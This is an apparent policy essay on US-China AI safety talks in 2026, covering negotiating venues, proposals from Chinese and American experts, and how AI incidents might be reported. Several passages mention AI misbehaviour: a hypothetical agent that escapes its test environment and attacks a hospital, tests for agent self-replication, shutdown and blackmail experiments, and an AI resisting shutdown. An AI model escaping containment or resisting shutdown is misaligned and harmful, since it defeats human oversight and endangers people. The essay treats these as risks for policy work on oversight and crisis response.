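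Easy contact doesn't guarantee results. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that a Chinese think tank asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model and that Amodei refused.

The experts may not speak for the people whose behaviour an agreement would have to change. Chinese company laboratories, for example, seem to give loss of control much less priority than the scientists do. A Tsinghua professor also cannot promise how the armed forces will use AI. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

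Senior officials have kept control of the formal talks. He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The commerce ministry described the AI discussion as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Experts can advise He Lifeng on what to propose, but they cannot accept an American offer on his behalf.

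#### Does Beijing have a single position?

Yaqiu Wang argues that American negotiators carry the pressures of an open debate into negotiations, while Beijing brings "a more unified state position". In the United States, courts, companies, campaigners and local communities push AI policy in different directions. Chinese experts can advise the government and citizens can complain online, but neither group can put independent pressure on it. Wang warns American officials not to assume that Beijing's priorities cover everything people in China worry about.

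Matt Sheehan's research on how China makes AI rules qualifies this. A magazine article about delivery riders led to a clause on workers' rights, and Tencent probably influenced the name and scope of the rules on deepfakes. Outsiders can therefore change what the government wants before its officials go abroad. But in each case a regulator chose to listen, which is compatible with Wang's main point. Both examples also concern domestic rules, and officials may be less willing to take outside advice on relations with the United States.

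A unified position could make an agreement easier to reach, because Beijing could accept a deal without worrying that a lawsuit or a hostile campaign would stop it. It could also make the agreement harder to trust. If Beijing later ignored the deal, no independent group in China could safely protest, and journalists might not be able to report that a company had hidden an accident.

Foreigners would have to find other ways to check. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so American or British researchers can test many released models without China's permission. They can't test a model that a company keeps for its own use this way.

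### Would Beijing negotiate in good faith?

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He wrote the article before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He thinks China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and that they want safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology.

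His main evidence is the Chinese delegation's complaints about export controls in Geneva. He also cites China's long refusal to accept substantial limits on its weapons. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

McGuire adds that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

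He therefore recommends talks confined to safety, along with much tighter export controls. He estimates that the controls could extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. With a lead that long, he argues, Beijing would fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries.

Events since then have partly contradicted him. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed an incident alert system to He Lifeng. Within a week, and without an AI disaster to prompt them, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents.

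But China gives up very little by accepting a channel for warnings. McGuire's central prediction was that Beijing would refuse to limit its own AI development, and the September agreement did not require such limits. Ng reported that the dispute over chips was still unresolved in November.

He says that any agreement would be impossible to verify, yet his remedy depends on Beijing obeying a later one for fear that the United States would catch it cheating. He thinks superior American AI would make verification possible, but he does not explain how it would detect a secret training run.

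Tighter controls could also confirm what some Chinese commentators already believe. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Asia Times (2026) reports a widespread view among Chinese commentators that more controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Self-sufficiency would take time. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

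#### An exchange without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander propose talks that would depend less on good faith, because neither side would have to give anything up. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test for a few dangers:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- errors that could seriously damage critical infrastructure.

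Each government would then use whatever it found helpful. Sheehan calls this "parallel" action. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example, since each president already wanted humans to control the decision to use them and neither made this depend on the other.

They agree with McGuire that export controls should stay off the agenda. They would also leave out Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop releasing open models, which Beijing would see as an attempt to hold back its companies. But McGuire wants to use the talks to prepare for an agreement that limits what both countries develop, while they think the exchange is worth having even if it never leads to one.

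Their proposal is more realistic, but it would work only where each country already has a reason to act. Two governments that both fear a terrorist attack will compare ways to prevent one. But if each fears that a safety test will delay its best model by six months, exchanging methods won't give either much reason to test first.

Even an exchange of methods risks revealing secrets. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials recommend the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably decide to send diplomats but no engineers. The two governments could reveal less by starting with tests of models that anyone can already download.

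### What three Chinese experts proposed in May 2026

Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, three Chinese specialists published suggestions for the talks. AI Safety in China summarised the suggestions and noted that they did not represent official policy.

| Expert | What the two countries should do | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Xiao Qian**, Tsinghua University | Compare safety tests; rehearse AI emergencies, together or in parallel; agree on terms; set up communication about incidents | Stick to narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same risk |
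| **Sun Chenghao**, Tsinghua University | Extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and the UN; work out detailed ways to assess and control the risks | Both sides must find the red lines acceptable; a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic |
| **Cai Cuihong**, Fudan University | Share incident reports, testing methods and ways to detect deepfakes; set up early warning and crisis communication | Exchange must be mutual, cover only high-risk subjects and leave room for developing countries |

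Xiao's plan is closest to MacCarthy and Schonander's. Xiao calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and wants to begin with practical work. Agreeing on terms would be especially useful for a word like *anquan*.

Sun's idea of red lines would make the 2024 statement more precise. For example, the two countries might allow AI to sort satellite images but forbid it from recommending a launch. Sun also suggests discussing jobs, climate change and public health. These subjects would give more Chinese ministries a reason to take part but could distract from the more dangerous ones.

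Cai sets the strictest conditions. Cai writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into systems of risk assessment that the United States designed alone, so American officials could not simply give China a list of tests and ask for the results. Cai also objects to using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange. McGuire's policy of stopping Chinese companies from renting American chips through the cloud would probably break that condition.

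Cai's demand for mutual exchange also differs from the parallel action in MacCarthy and Schonander's plan, under which China would adopt a good test even if the United States did not. Cai's condition could give China a reason to withhold its methods until the Americans shared theirs. The two sides could reduce this problem by exchanging documents of the same kind on the same day.

### Could foreign money discredit Chinese safety groups?

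Some foreigners who want more AI safety research in China have considered funding it, but others think this could backfire. If a foreign foundation suddenly gave millions of dollars to Chinese safety groups, officials might see this as a campaign to slow China's AI development. They might then shut the groups down and distrust the whole subject of AI safety.

The fear is plausible, since state media already warn that safety talks may be a form of containment and the government has suppressed many independent organisations. But those who make this argument do not name a Chinese AI safety group that has suffered in this way. Refusing to help also hurts independent safety researchers in China, who have very little money.

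The purpose of the money probably matters. A joint experiment with a Chinese university, paid for through a registered partner, looks like ordinary science. A foreign grant to campaign for limits on Chinese AI would be much easier to attack.

Foreigners can also influence Chinese thinking without funding anyone. Foreign researchers published the shutdown and blackmail experiments that CAICT later described to Chinese companies in its January 2026 report.

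### Who would report an AI incident?

Incident reporting is a good test of what China's venues can contribute, because the US and Chinese governments have already accepted the idea. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed China's acceptance. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that experts see cybersecurity and crisis management as possible areas for cooperation despite the mistrust.

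Details of the U.S.-China AI dialogue are still missing. In September, it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the dialogue or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

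Suppose a Chinese company is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent breaks out of the test environment and starts attacking computers at an American hospital. A useful warning would require data about the attack, experts who understand it and someone with authority to contact Washington.

| What China would need | Who could supply it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The company, its cloud provider and CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team | The company may try to hide the accident |
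| Experts | CNCERT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT | They answer to different parts of the state |
| Authority | He Lifeng or an official he appoints; top leaders if the military is involved | Officials may wait for approval while the attack continues |

The company would have the best data, because its engineers could see what the agent had done. The CAC's registry might have no record of an agent that the company had not offered to the public. CNCERT might notice the attack on its own, but it would then have to work out which company was responsible.

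Experts would have to find out whether the agent had acted on its own or been told to attack. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested agents for self-replication and models for hacking ability, so its researchers would know what to look for. TC260's working group on AI safety already includes people from that laboratory, CAICT and CNCERT. TC260 could extend its guide to AI emergencies to cover frontier risks and decide in advance what a report should contain, though a standards committee is too slow to manage an emergency itself.

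None of these experts has the authority to send an official warning. CnAISDA's members know whom to call abroad, but an American official could not treat a call from Tsinghua as a message from the Chinese government. He Lifeng's trade team has the clearest connection to Bessent, but it would need technical advice within hours from institutions it doesn't run.

The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Chinese officials treat political content as part of AI *anquan*, so they might want to report an American chatbot that spread forbidden claims about Taiwan. American officials would probably refuse to discuss it. A definition based on what an AI system did, such as breaking into a computer or resisting shutdown, would avoid most of that argument.

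Americans might not believe even a prompt warning. Xiao warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and Americans might suspect China of passing off real hacking as an accident. China could make its message more credible by including the internet addresses the agent was operating from. The hospital could block them and see at once whether the attack weakened. China would not have to reveal how the company had trained the agent.

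The emergency exercises that Xiao proposed could test this before a real accident. Each government would give its own officials the same invented incident and time how long they took to send a warning. If the Chinese message took three days because the company was waiting for a ministry and the ministry was waiting for He's office, officials could authorize someone to send the first alert without waiting. The Americans might find a similar delay between an AI company and the Treasury.
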